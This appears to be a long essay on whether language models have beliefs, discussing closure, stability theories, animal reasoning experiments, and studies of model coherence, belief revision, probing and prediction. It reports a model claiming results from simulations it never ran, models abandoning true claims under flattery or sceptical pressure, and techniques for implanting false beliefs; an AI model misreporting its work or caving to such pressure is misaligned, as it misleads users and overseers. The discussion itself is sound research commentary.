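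He accepts this result and supports it with a smaller case. One expert tells Jennifer that team A won't win a match, another tells her that team B won't, and she knows that draws are extremely rare. She plainly shouldn't believe both experts and also believe that one of them is wrong, but this gives little support to the verdict about the book. Once she combines the experts' evidence, her credence in each prediction should be around 0.5, so almost any theory implies that she should give up at least one of them. In the book case, the credence in each claim remains 0.99.

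Leitgeb restores closure without requiring a credence of 1. On his stability theory, belief depends on a way of dividing up the possibilities, as well as on their probabilities. In the simplest version, the subject's strongest belief B must satisfy:

P(B | E) > 1/2 for every E that is compatible with B and has a probability above 0,

where B and E are built from the cells of the division. In other words, B must remain more likely than not whatever the subject might learn, as long as it doesn't rule B out. The subject then believes B and everything that follows from B, so closure is guaranteed.

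Suppose a parcel is in an apartment building with probability 0.6, at the depot with probability 0.3 and in the van with probability 0.1. A courier who divides the possibilities in this way can believe that it is in the building. The probability rises to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, if he learns that it isn't in the van, and to about 0.86 if he learns that it isn't at the depot. Now suppose he divides the building into its ten flats, with a probability of 0.06 for each. He might learn that the parcel is either in flat 7 or at the depot, and the probability that it is in the building would fall to 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. So he can no longer believe that it is in the building. He can believe only that it is in one of the twelve places. Any proposition that includes a flat but leaves out some other place fails the test, because he might learn that the parcel is in one of those two places, and the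 one left out is at least as probable as the flat. A proposition that includes none of the flats has a probability of at most 0.4 to begin with.

The lottery case works the same way. A subject can believe that ticket 1 won't win if that is the only question, but if she treats each of the 1,000 tickets as a separate possibility, she can't believe of any ticket that it will lose. This avoids the contradiction, but the courier's case shows a problem. His credence that the parcel is in the building stays at 0.6, yet he stops believing it because someone asks which flat, which is odd. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) also makes belief relative to a question, which it represents as a division of the possibilities, and argues that its framework compares favourably with Leitgeb's.

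In both Clarke's model and Leitgeb's, the alternatives most naturally come from the subject's own situation. A contextualist about "believes" could instead take them from the ascriber's conversation. A dispatcher deciding whether to send the van back to the depot could then truly say that the courier believes the parcel is in the building, while a colleague going from door to door could truly say that the courier doesn't.

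Moss, in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, starts from a tension that threshold views make worse. Fully believing something seems incompatible with doubting it, yet it is hard to accept that belief requires a credence of 1, since people are rarely certain. On her view, belief does require certainty, and people speak loosely when they ascribe belief to someone who is nearly certain. Closure under conjunction then holds, because anyone who is certain of each of 100 claims should be certain of them all. Jennifer's book isn't a counterexample, because strictly speaking she believes none of her claims. Keeping closure this way has a serious drawback, since it implies that most people don't strictly believe most of what others say they believe.

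### Minds in fragments

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave up the assumption that a person has a single system of beliefs. Lewis used himself as an example. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him on different occasions. Each fragment was consistent and closed, but he had never combined the fragments.

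If s₁, …, sₙ are the sets of worlds that fit each fragment, then S believes p if and only if p is true throughout at least one of them. S therefore still believes whatever follows from any single belief, but doesn't believe the conjunction of p and q when p comes only from one fragment and q only from another. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum similarly divide beliefs into separate stores, although they think of beliefs as stored sentences. On either account, people can learn something without new evidence by thinking it through, because doing so brings separate beliefs together.

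Fragments can explain how a detective fails to connect two things he believes, but not how someone fails to believe Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true in every world and so belongs to every fragment. Clarke's and Leitgeb's models have the same problem if they use only worlds in which all the theorems are true. Stalnaker answered that people who seem ignorant of mathematics are really ignorant about language. They don't know that a certain sentence expresses the one proposition that is true in every world. This is more plausible for a student who has forgotten what "prime" means than for Mary, who seems to understand "1 + 4 = 7" and to have made an arithmetic mistake.

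### Does failing closure show that models don't believe?

The argument against belief in language models can now be set out like this:

1. A subject has beliefs only if it believes everything that follows from them.
2. No language model does this.
3. So no language model has beliefs.

The second premise is true because models are finite. People sometimes give other reasons. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of false and unfounded outputs from language models, argues that logical inconsistencies in them are unavoidable, but its reasons don't show this. It appeals partly to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which it takes to prevent a model from proving that its own process of generating text is consistent. The theorem says that a consistent formal system of a certain kind can't prove its own consistency, but a system that can't prove this may still contain no contradictions.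 The survey also appeals to the halting problem, which is that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. We can still know that a particular program will stop, for example one with a limit of 1,000 words. The survey's best reason is that models produce text one piece at a time, with nothing to guarantee that the whole is coherent. This is also true of people in conversation, and it makes contradictions likely but not inevitable.

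Evidence about consistency can't settle whether a model's beliefs meet the closure standard. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI systems lie, found that larger models more often passed checks for giving the same answer to related questions. A model could pass every such check and still have no opinion about what its answers jointly imply. Models also draw conclusions that don't follow. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) counts every proposition a model considers true as one of its beliefs, including those it derives by combining others. In one illustration, a model combines "fish have gills" with "swallows fly as if swimming" and concludes that swallows are fish. This is a fault in reasoning, but it doesn't violate closure, which requires a subject to have certain beliefs but doesn't rule any out.

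The first premise is the weak one. If it were true, we could replace "language model" with "person" and have an equally good argument that no person has beliefs. A defender might reply that closure is an ideal that believers ought to approach. That is a reasonable claim about rationality, and it fits Clarke's point about the hold that valid arguments have on people. But someone who falls short of the ideal still has beliefs, and anyone who calls a model's beliefs incoherent in this sense has already accepted that it has some.

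Requiring closure only within each fragment of a system's beliefs is too weak a standard to count people as believers while excluding models. Anyone can describe a set of unrelated answers as a set of fragments with one answer in each, and an office printer would meet the standard with a single fragment in which the tray is empty. To exclude such cases, a theory would have to say what makes something a single fragment, for instance that its contents guide many different actions together, but that condition would then exclude them without any help from closure.

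A graded version is more promising. It measures the share of consequences that a subject accepts, out of all those it could reach from its beliefs in at most k simple steps. Researchers can ask the subject about each consequence (the prompted form) or check whether the subject uses it when nobody has mentioned it (the unprompted form). On the prompted form, a cut-off low enough to admit ordinary adults would also admit models that can write long mathematical proofs, and one low enough to admit three-year-olds would admit many weaker models too. The unprompted form could exclude some of these models, since a model might state a rule correctly when asked and ignore it while carrying out a task. But Ellen, who asserts a false rule about Spanish nouns and speaks correctly anyway, has a similar gap between what she says and what she does. Experiments on reasoning could test whether the gap is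 typically wider in models, and even if it is, someone would still have to decide how wide a gap is compatible with belief. Developers can also try to narrow the gap. *Believe It or Not* (2025) cites a method called deductive closure training, which Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues proposed in 2024 to make models more coherent and easier to update.

Closure plays little part in other standards for belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* asks whether an observer can infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. A model could do well on this test and still fail to draw many consequences of its beliefs, as long as its failures were predictable.

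Graded closure fits more naturally as one of several conditions for belief, with the conversation determining which consequences matter. When Ana says that her model believes Paris is the capital of France, she needs it to conclude that a customer who wants a hotel in the capital wants one in Paris, but not that either Paris is the capital or Napoleon was a dentist. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions would require more. If the model records that a patient is allergic to penicillin and then approves amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, the doctors have good reason to deny that it believes the patient is allergic, even if it reports the allergy correctly whenever they ask.

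## How animals and language models do on tests of inference and revision

A subject that has beliefs would normally draw conclusions from them and change them when it gets new evidence. Psychologists usually test animals for this by hiding food, and computer scientists test language models by asking them questions. An animal or a model can get the right answer without inferring anything, so it matters what a simpler process would have produced.

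### Finding food by elimination

A disjunctive syllogism is an inference of the form "A or B, not A, therefore B." To test apes for something similar, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups, shows the ape that one is empty and lets it choose. Josep Call found in 2004 that great apes could find the food in this test. But an ape that merely avoids the empty cup will also pick the right one, because there is only one other.

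Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, made it less plausible that chimpanzees merely avoid empty cups. They let chimpanzees choose a cup, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. Chimpanzees that hadn't seen where the food went were more likely to accept, as if they recognised that they might have guessed wrong. They also adjusted their choices when they learned what was in the other cup. A chimpanzee that learns the other cup is empty has good reason to turn down the smaller reward, but a tendency to avoid empty cups wouldn't make it value its own cup more. Jones and Call conclude that solving a disjunctive syllogism doesn't require language. The chimpanzees might still have thought only that the food was more likely to be in their cup, without being sure.

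A version with four cups can separate these possibilities. The experimenter hides one piece of food in each of two pairs of cups and then opens one cup. If it is empty, the other cup in that pair must contain food, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance of containing food. If the open cup contains food, its partner must be empty. A perfect reasoner would therefore choose the opened cup's partner after seeing an empty cup, and a cup from the other pair after seeing food. An ape that chose at random among the three closed cups would pick from the other pair two-thirds of the time in both cases.

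*Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* compares how often two groups of apes picked from the other pair of cups after seeing that a cup was empty or full. In an earlier experiment by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees did so on 52% of trials after seeing an empty cup and 85% after seeing a full one. If they had only been avoiding the empty cup, the first figure would have been near 67%. But they still picked from the other pair far more often than they would have if they had been certain that the empty cup's partner held an item. Engelmann's team concluded that chimpanzees reason about probabilities and, without language, have no concept of certainty. In the newer group of great apes, the figures were 60% and 69%, and the chimpanzees in that group didn't follow the pattern. The two groups may have differed in how much experience they had of such tasks.

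Irene Pepperberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that a grey parrot called Griffin passed a four-cup task. But Griffin had learned to use some English words, so his success is weaker evidence about animals without language training.

In tests of transitive inference, a trainer rewards an animal for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offers it B and D, which it has never seen together. Choosing B could reflect an inference from the order, or just a stronger association between B and reward, since B has appeared with A, which is always rewarded, and D with E, which never is. In 2019 Greg Jensen and colleagues tested the association explanation on monkeys by varying the size of the rewards so that pursuing larger ones conflicted with following the order. The monkeys still learned to follow the order. This rules out simple reward association for these monkeys, but they may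 have chosen by remembering the items as a list rather than by reasoning from one pair to the next.

### Chimpanzees that weigh evidence

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, studied how chimpanzees respond to conflicting clues. They ran five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda, with groups of 15 to 23 animals, according to Nautilus. In the first, seeing food in a container was a strong clue and hearing it rattle was a weak one. A chimpanzee chose a container after one clue, received a second clue that favoured a different container, and could then change its choice.

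An ideal reasoner would combine the clues using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by how much more likely each clue is if the food is in one place rather than the other. Suppose a glimpse of food is 20 times as likely if the food is there, and a rattle three times as likely. A chimpanzee that starts with even odds, glimpses food on the left and hears a rattle on the right should give odds of 20 to 3 that the food is on the left, a probability of about 0.87. The order of the clues doesn't change these odds, so the chimpanzee should keep its first choice if the glimpse came first and switch if the rattle came first.

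The chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other one, Nautilus reports. If they had just followed the latest clue, they would have switched every time. But they could have been choosing whichever container had the more striking clue, without weighing the evidence. Later experiments made this explanation less likely. In one that ScienceAlert describes, the researchers removed the container with the strong evidence to see whether the chimpanzees had kept track of the weaker evidence for another. They also compared a new weak clue with a repetition of an old one, which gives an ideal reasoner no reason to change its mind.

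In the last and most impressive experiment, a chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box, and then the experimenter pulled out a stone. The stone removed the reason for choosing that box but gave no direct evidence for the other one. An abstract for ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes what appears to be the same experiment and its control, in which the experimenter pulled out a leaf. A leaf wouldn't have made the noise, so the rattle still suggested food. Chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after seeing the stone than after seeing the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001). They also switched more often after learning that a visual clue had misled them. If seeing something inedible had put them off, they should have switched as often after the leaf as after the stone.

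Engelmann, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that it is very hard to explain this behaviour "without appealing to some notion of reflection". If he is right, chimpanzees think about their own reasons for believing things, which Davidson thought impossible without language. But the stone could also have made the noise, and an animal that understood this would expect food in the box less strongly even if it never thought about its own beliefs. So the results are good evidence that chimpanzees revise beliefs rationally, and weaker evidence that they have beliefs about beliefs.

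An experiment in which old and new evidence were equally strong bears more directly on reflection. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* found that when the two conflicted, both apes and young children looked for more evidence, starting with the place they had originally favoured. This suggests that they kept the earlier belief in mind instead of just replacing it. Apes responded more to conflicting physical evidence than to disagreement from a peer, while young children responded more to the disagreement.

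Chimpanzees don't use all sounds equally well. In *Inferring Unseen Causes*, 11 chimpanzees had to use the sound of a shaken box to infer its material, and from that work out where a ball was. They were right 50% of the time, which is chance level. Three-year-old children also failed, but four- and five-year-olds succeeded.

### Whether a fact spreads through a model

Language models can fail to draw conclusions that seem much easier than these. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues named one such failure the reversal curse. When they asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time. Models they trained on sentences of the form "A is B" also failed to learn that B is A. If the sentence was in the context window, though, models could reverse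 it. So they could make the inference, but training had stored the fact in a form that worked in only one direction. Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in 2024 by also training models on reversed text.

Developers can also give a model a false belief and test whether the model does more than repeat it, which is a much higher standard. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tests whether an implanted fact affects answers to questions several steps removed from it, whether it survives when someone challenges the model, and whether its internal representation resembles those of facts the model had already learned. Prompting and direct edits to the weights produced only shallow changes. Training on many artificial documents that treated the fact as true often made it behave like ordinary knowledge, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained brittle.

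Making models larger doesn't reliably fix gaps in their inferences. A cat is at least as likely to be up a tree as to be up an oak, because every oak is a tree. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that models often violate constraints of this kind, and that smaller models were more likely than larger ones to give the broader claim, such as the cat being up a tree, the higher probability. According to the paper, this doesn't justify concluding that larger models reason worse overall.

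### When models ought to be coherent

A model with incoherent probabilities may not be making a mistake. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it.

Some agree with the normativists that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. The states of a model trained only to predict text are good or bad according to how well they help it predict, so if a false picture of the world predicted the text better, nothing would be wrong with that picture. On their view, such a model has no beliefs, and since the text it learns from is full of contradictions, there is no reason why it ought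 to be consistent.

If developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states also acquire the purpose of being true. They can then count as beliefs, and the model ought to avoid contradictions among them because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues think that adding a camera, or training on text chosen for its truth, could have a similar effect. They acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. A chatbot trained both to predict text and to answer truthfully also faces conflicting demands, so a contradiction in its answers might be a failure of rationality or a success at modelling contradictory text.

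Norms about degrees of belief make sense only if models have credences, and a probability for the next word isn't one. Hofweber and colleagues propose to get from one to the other by what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", and add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes. Call this total as(p), and the total for replies that amount to no ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

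cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing the probability of yes by the sum of the probabilities of yes and no leaves out evasive replies, such as a statement that an AI can't discuss the matter. If a model gives 0.60 to yes, 0.15 to no and 0.25 to evasions, its credence in p is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in p and not-p add up to 1. The same model might get 0.3 when asked whether p is false, for a total of 1.1.

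The model would lose money if it bet according to these numbers. It should be willing to pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if p is true and 30 cents for one worth $1 if p is false, so it would spend $1.10 to get back $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve betting. Inaccuracy can be measured by adding up the squares of the distances between the credences and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Credences of 0.8 and 0.3 score 0.13 if p is true and 1.13 if it is false. Credences of 0.75 and 0.25 score 0.125 and 1.125, so they are more accurate either way. Any incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate either way, which gives anything that aims at the truth a reason to be coherent.

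The formula measures only what the model would say, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it fails for a model that lies. The credence it gives also changes whenever the context window changes the probability of a "yes", so it is best understood as giving the credences of one instance of the model.

### How coherent their probabilities are

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model a stock's recent returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, although the separate probabilities add up to 0.7833. They measured incoherence as the profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. This ranged from about 0.2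 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became less coherent when the user added an irrelevant remark, such as that he had drunk coffee that morning or that his phone battery was at 70%. Chance variation explains little of its incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical when the researchers asked the same question five times.

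In these tests each question went to a fresh instance that could not see the other answers, whereas a person answering the questions on different days could remember some of her earlier answers. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, models usually broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one out of 30. So whether "the model" has coherent credences depends partly on whether the phrase means one instance or the weights that many instances share.

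Coherence at one time doesn't guarantee good revision. Filbry and colleagues also invented families of proteins, told models exactly how likely each laboratory result was for each family, and compared the models' conclusions with those Bayes' rule requires. Models that had to answer immediately did badly. Three of the newer ones came very close to the correct probabilities when they could reason at length first. In a version too complicated to solve exactly, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could write and run code, it did about as well as the ideal reasoner.

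Departing from Bayes' rule doesn't always hurt performance, however. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take evidence into account. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. They infer that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong. Exact reasoning from wrong assumptions can produce larger errors than a rough method that partly corrects for them. A subject that breaks Bayes' rule may therefore still be responding sensibly to evidence.

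Hofweber and colleagues thought in 2024 that norms for updating beliefs didn't yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Editing a model's weights changes its beliefs from outside, not in response to reasons. But a laboratory result in the context window does seem to count as evidence, at least for that instance of the model. Models can also be coherent where, on Hofweber and colleagues' view, no norm requires it. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) studied only models trained solely to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. This may be because the people who wrote the training text often updated sensibly.

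### Giving way without evidence

A subject should also keep a belief when it has no good reason to give it up. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this with five claims that few people would abandon in conversation, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tried to get 16 models to abandon these claims without offering any evidence against the claims themselves. Some prompts appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model can't know anything because it only repeats patterns in its training data, or used the model's earlier concessions against it.

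Every model eventually gave in. The eight available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of the eight from February 2026, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, resisted appeals to friendship but yielded to philosophical arguments about their own knowledge. A person who couldn't answer a sceptic would probably say so and go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4, but none of the models did this.

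Sokol and colleagues' test was severe, because they ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way even once, including by suspending judgement. They don't report how often the models failed, and they didn't try the same conversations on people. A model that outputs "The Earth is flat" after a user begs it to take a risk with him may also be playing along, although the researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers. So the study shows that these claims weren't immune to pressure, but it doesn't show that models hold them as loosely as any other claim. All 16 models are older than some that Andrews and Sarkar tested.

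*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models' beliefs by how stable they are. Beliefs about where cities are were more stable on average (0.88) than beliefs about what medicines are for (0.71). Among beliefs that a model held with similar confidence, the less stable ones usually changed more when a user repeatedly challenged them, so confidence alone doesn't show how well a belief will hold up in a conversation. Ben wanted the model to go on accepting that Paris is the capital when a user merely insists otherwise, so these studies are more relevant to him than any test of the model's geography.

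### Must a believer respond to evidence?

Carolina Flores holds that revision isn't just one feature of belief among others. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, defends this condition:

S believes that p only if S has the capacity to respond to evidence bearing on p by rationally updating that belief.

She thinks one of the main purposes of the concept of belief is to pick out attitudes that we can change by offering evidence, as opposed to bullying or appealing to emotion. If someone believes a bridge is open, it makes sense to show them a photograph of the gap in it. This would be pointless if they were only imagining that the bridge is open, because they could accept the evidence and go on imagining.

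The condition requires a capacity to respond to evidence, which need not succeed every time. Distraction, social pressure or a wish to keep the belief can block this capacity, and Flores calls such obstacles masks. She argues that even people with clinical delusions usually have the capacity. They often try hard to avoid evidence against the delusion, which would be unnecessary if the evidence had no effect, and many give up the delusion during successful therapy.

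Many animals meet Flores's condition, since responding to evidence requires neither language nor reflection. Bees seem to update their mental maps when another bee's dance tells them about a source of pollen. Caterpillars fail because they climb trees by moving towards the light, and if someone puts a lamp at the bottom, they climb down and starve. Flores also excludes attitudes that change only through repeated association, because a single piece of evidence can be enough to change a belief. Schleihauf's chimpanzees clearly pass, since one stone was enough to send them to the other box.

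When a language model can reason before answering, an instance of it can revise its probabilities almost perfectly after one new result. But the weights stay the same, so the next instance starts without the evidence. Changing what the weights store takes further training, often on many documents, which looks more like repeated association than like learning from a photograph. If Flores is right, the instance is therefore the best candidate for a believer, and its revised belief lasts only as long as it has access to the evidence.

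In the conversations about the flat Earth, the researchers offered no evidence against the Earth's being round, so the results don't show that models lack the capacity to respond rationally to evidence. Flores's condition requires that evidence can change a belief, but it allows other things to change the belief too. Anyone who thinks a belief must also withstand flattery and bad arguments needs a separate condition of stability.

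Masks make the condition difficult to test. If a model ignores decisive evidence, someone who thinks it has beliefs can always suggest that something got in the way, such as having to answer at once. This suggestion is reasonable if the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed, as the models did when given time to reason. Without such a test, the same suggestion could be used to defend any claim that a system has beliefs.

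It is also unclear whether people always ascribe beliefs for the purpose Flores describes, and she agrees that they use the concept to predict behaviour too. A driver might have a completely fixed conviction that the bridge is open and rely on it in every plan. Flores denies that this is a belief, because calling it one would wrongly suggest that others could reason with the driver about it. But a friend who wants to know which way the driver will go does not need to reason with her. A contextualist could accept Flores's condition in conversations about persuading someone and drop it in conversations about what they will do.

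### How the subjects compare

Chimpanzees and language models both meet a standard that requires only some sensitivity to what evidence rules out. It is doubtful that chimpanzees meet a standard that requires treating a conclusion as certain when the premises guarantee it. Even the more successful group chose from the wrong pair of cups on about half of the trials in which they could tell from an empty cup where food must be. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey found in 2016 that children can pass four-cup tasks from about the age of three. Language models do best when a task states its premises in words, and they can then outdo most people at working out what follows. But they may fail to use a fact they learned in training when asked about it from an unexpected direction.

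People would do badly on the stricter standards too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, about 85% of subjects thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Their answers broke the same rule that models break when they give a specific fact a higher probability than its broader consequence. A standard that excluded language models for having inconsistent probabilities would exclude most of these subjects. Many people also keep political and religious beliefs despite strong evidence against them. Stability might separate people from models more sharply, but testing this would require having the same conversations about the flat Earth with people.

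## Which standards language models meet

Ana required only that a proposition guide a model's searches and plans, while Ben also required sincerity and steadiness under pressure. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed other standards, based on a model's internal workings, its behavior and whether it feels anything. There is now good evidence about whether models meet some of these standards, but hardly anyone knows what would count as evidence for others.

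### A marker for truth

Researchers can test whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by offering her a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't collect the dollar and may have no use for it. But researchers can read and change any number in a model's network, which nobody can do with a brain. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) therefore proposes looking for beliefs inside the model, as internal states that mark a sentence as true or false, or as probable to some degree, and that help determine the model's output.

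Researchers look for such states with a probe, a small program that receives some of the network's internal numbers while the model processes a sentence. They train the probe on sentences they know to be true or false, until it can guess from those numbers alone whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that what a probe finds is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

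Accuracy requires most of the decoded beliefs to be true on subjects where the model ought to do well, such as well-known facts about cities. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why models succeed, and mostly false ones wouldn't. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to meet this condition. But their test sentences included positive statements such as "Penguins can fly" and no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had probably detected something that correlates with truth in positive sentences rather than truth itself. Other properties are harder to separate from truth. Most settled facts are also easy to check online and accepted by most Westerners, and a probe could be detecting either of those properties.

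Coherence requires sentences with the same meaning to get the same verdict. If the model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method must also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it has to be even or odd. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues used a form of coherence to train probes, which were also unreliable with negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because the set of sentences that most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent.

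The uniformity condition requires the same method of decoding to work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity when the pattern that separated true from false differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, since a pattern that kept changing would be of little use to anyone trying to read it. But if researchers learned to predict the pattern for each kind of sentence, the condition would be easier to satisfy even though the model hadn't changed, so uniformity is a more natural standard for judging a measuring technique than for judging whether a model has beliefs.

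The use standard requires a model to rely on the marker when it produces text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, then changed the internal numbers that seemed to encode "true" so that they encoded "false". If a model's answers get systematically worse after this change, it was probably using those numbers. The same kind of test is simpler for grammar. After "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and switching its marker from plural to singular should reverse this. A belief has no such fixed effect on output, because a model that aims to deceive needs true beliefs as much as one that aims to inform, but the two will output different things.

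Nobody has yet shown that a single state in a model meets all four conditions, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any does. If none does, they think it would be much less helpful to describe models as having beliefs. But the evidence they discuss comes mostly from probes built in 2022 and 2023, and a probe can fail because it was applied to the wrong part of the model.

Models more plausibly meet a weaker standard, which requires only that they represent the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) relies partly on an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, the researchers could identify from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited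 the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The model also played well from an opening that they had left out of its training. Later work suggests that it relied partly on a collection of rules of thumb, but it evidently kept track of the board.

A system can represent something without taking it to be true. A novelist can represent every street of a burning city without believing that there was a fire, and a language model continuing her novel may do the same. Herrmann and Levinstein's marker is meant to capture this difference, so the Othello result doesn't show that a model meets their standard.

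### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists don't need evidence about a model's internals, because what matters to them is whether beliefs predict its behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder based an experiment on this idea. Wilder explains in a blog post that predictability alone isn't enough, since a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Any behaviour also fits some sufficiently bizarre combination of beliefs and desires, so the experiment had to limit how a belief could be related to an action.

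Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. They received 16 separate requests for each case. In three, they had to estimate how likely the event was, once as a number and twice as multiple choice. In the other 13, they had to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

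Twelve of these decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In the third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Anyone who wants the best average result should make the same choice in all three.

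Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 of a model's answers to a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief that the patient was ill, or that the player was a werewolf. For a yes-or-no decision j, the probability P of a yes depends on z like this:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = αⱼ + βⱼ × ln(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0

The number βⱼ sets how sharply the decision responds to the belief. Together with αⱼ, it fixes the degree of belief above which a yes is more likely than a no. If αⱼ is 2.77 and βⱼ is 2, that threshold is 0.2. The model then recommends screening about 16% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2 and 94% of the time when z is 0.5. Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief never makes a yes less likely. Without such restrictions, a flexible enough formula could encode any pattern of answers in a single number. The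 probability that a model states is assumed to vary around z, which gives z its scale.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated the α's and β's from some cases and used them to make predictions about others they had set aside. For each new case, they worked out z from the model's three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' outputs. For weaker models, the scores were much lower, and the decisions tended to follow z only loosely. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

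A harder test used choices from two of the three ways of presenting a decision to predict choices in the third, or choices from two domains to predict those in the remaining one. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the best models, even when both the presentation and the domain were new, but became considerably worse for weaker models. Weaker models also showed framing effects, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model the paper examines for them.

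The strong models' success with new domains and instructions is better evidence of belief than their accuracy within one domain. A hospital program that computes the probability of kidney disease and compares it with a threshold would be perfectly predictable from that one number, yet few people would say that it believes anything. Unlike the strong models, it can't respond to questions about a new domain, such as werewolves, or follow an instruction that presents the same decision as a bet.

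Smolin and Wilder judge belief ascriptions only by how well they predict behavior, and leave open what else belief might require. The most capable models clearly meet this standard, but Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions, not plans carried out over days. They also warn that models may form and use beliefs through different mechanisms than people do.

### Acting on beliefs

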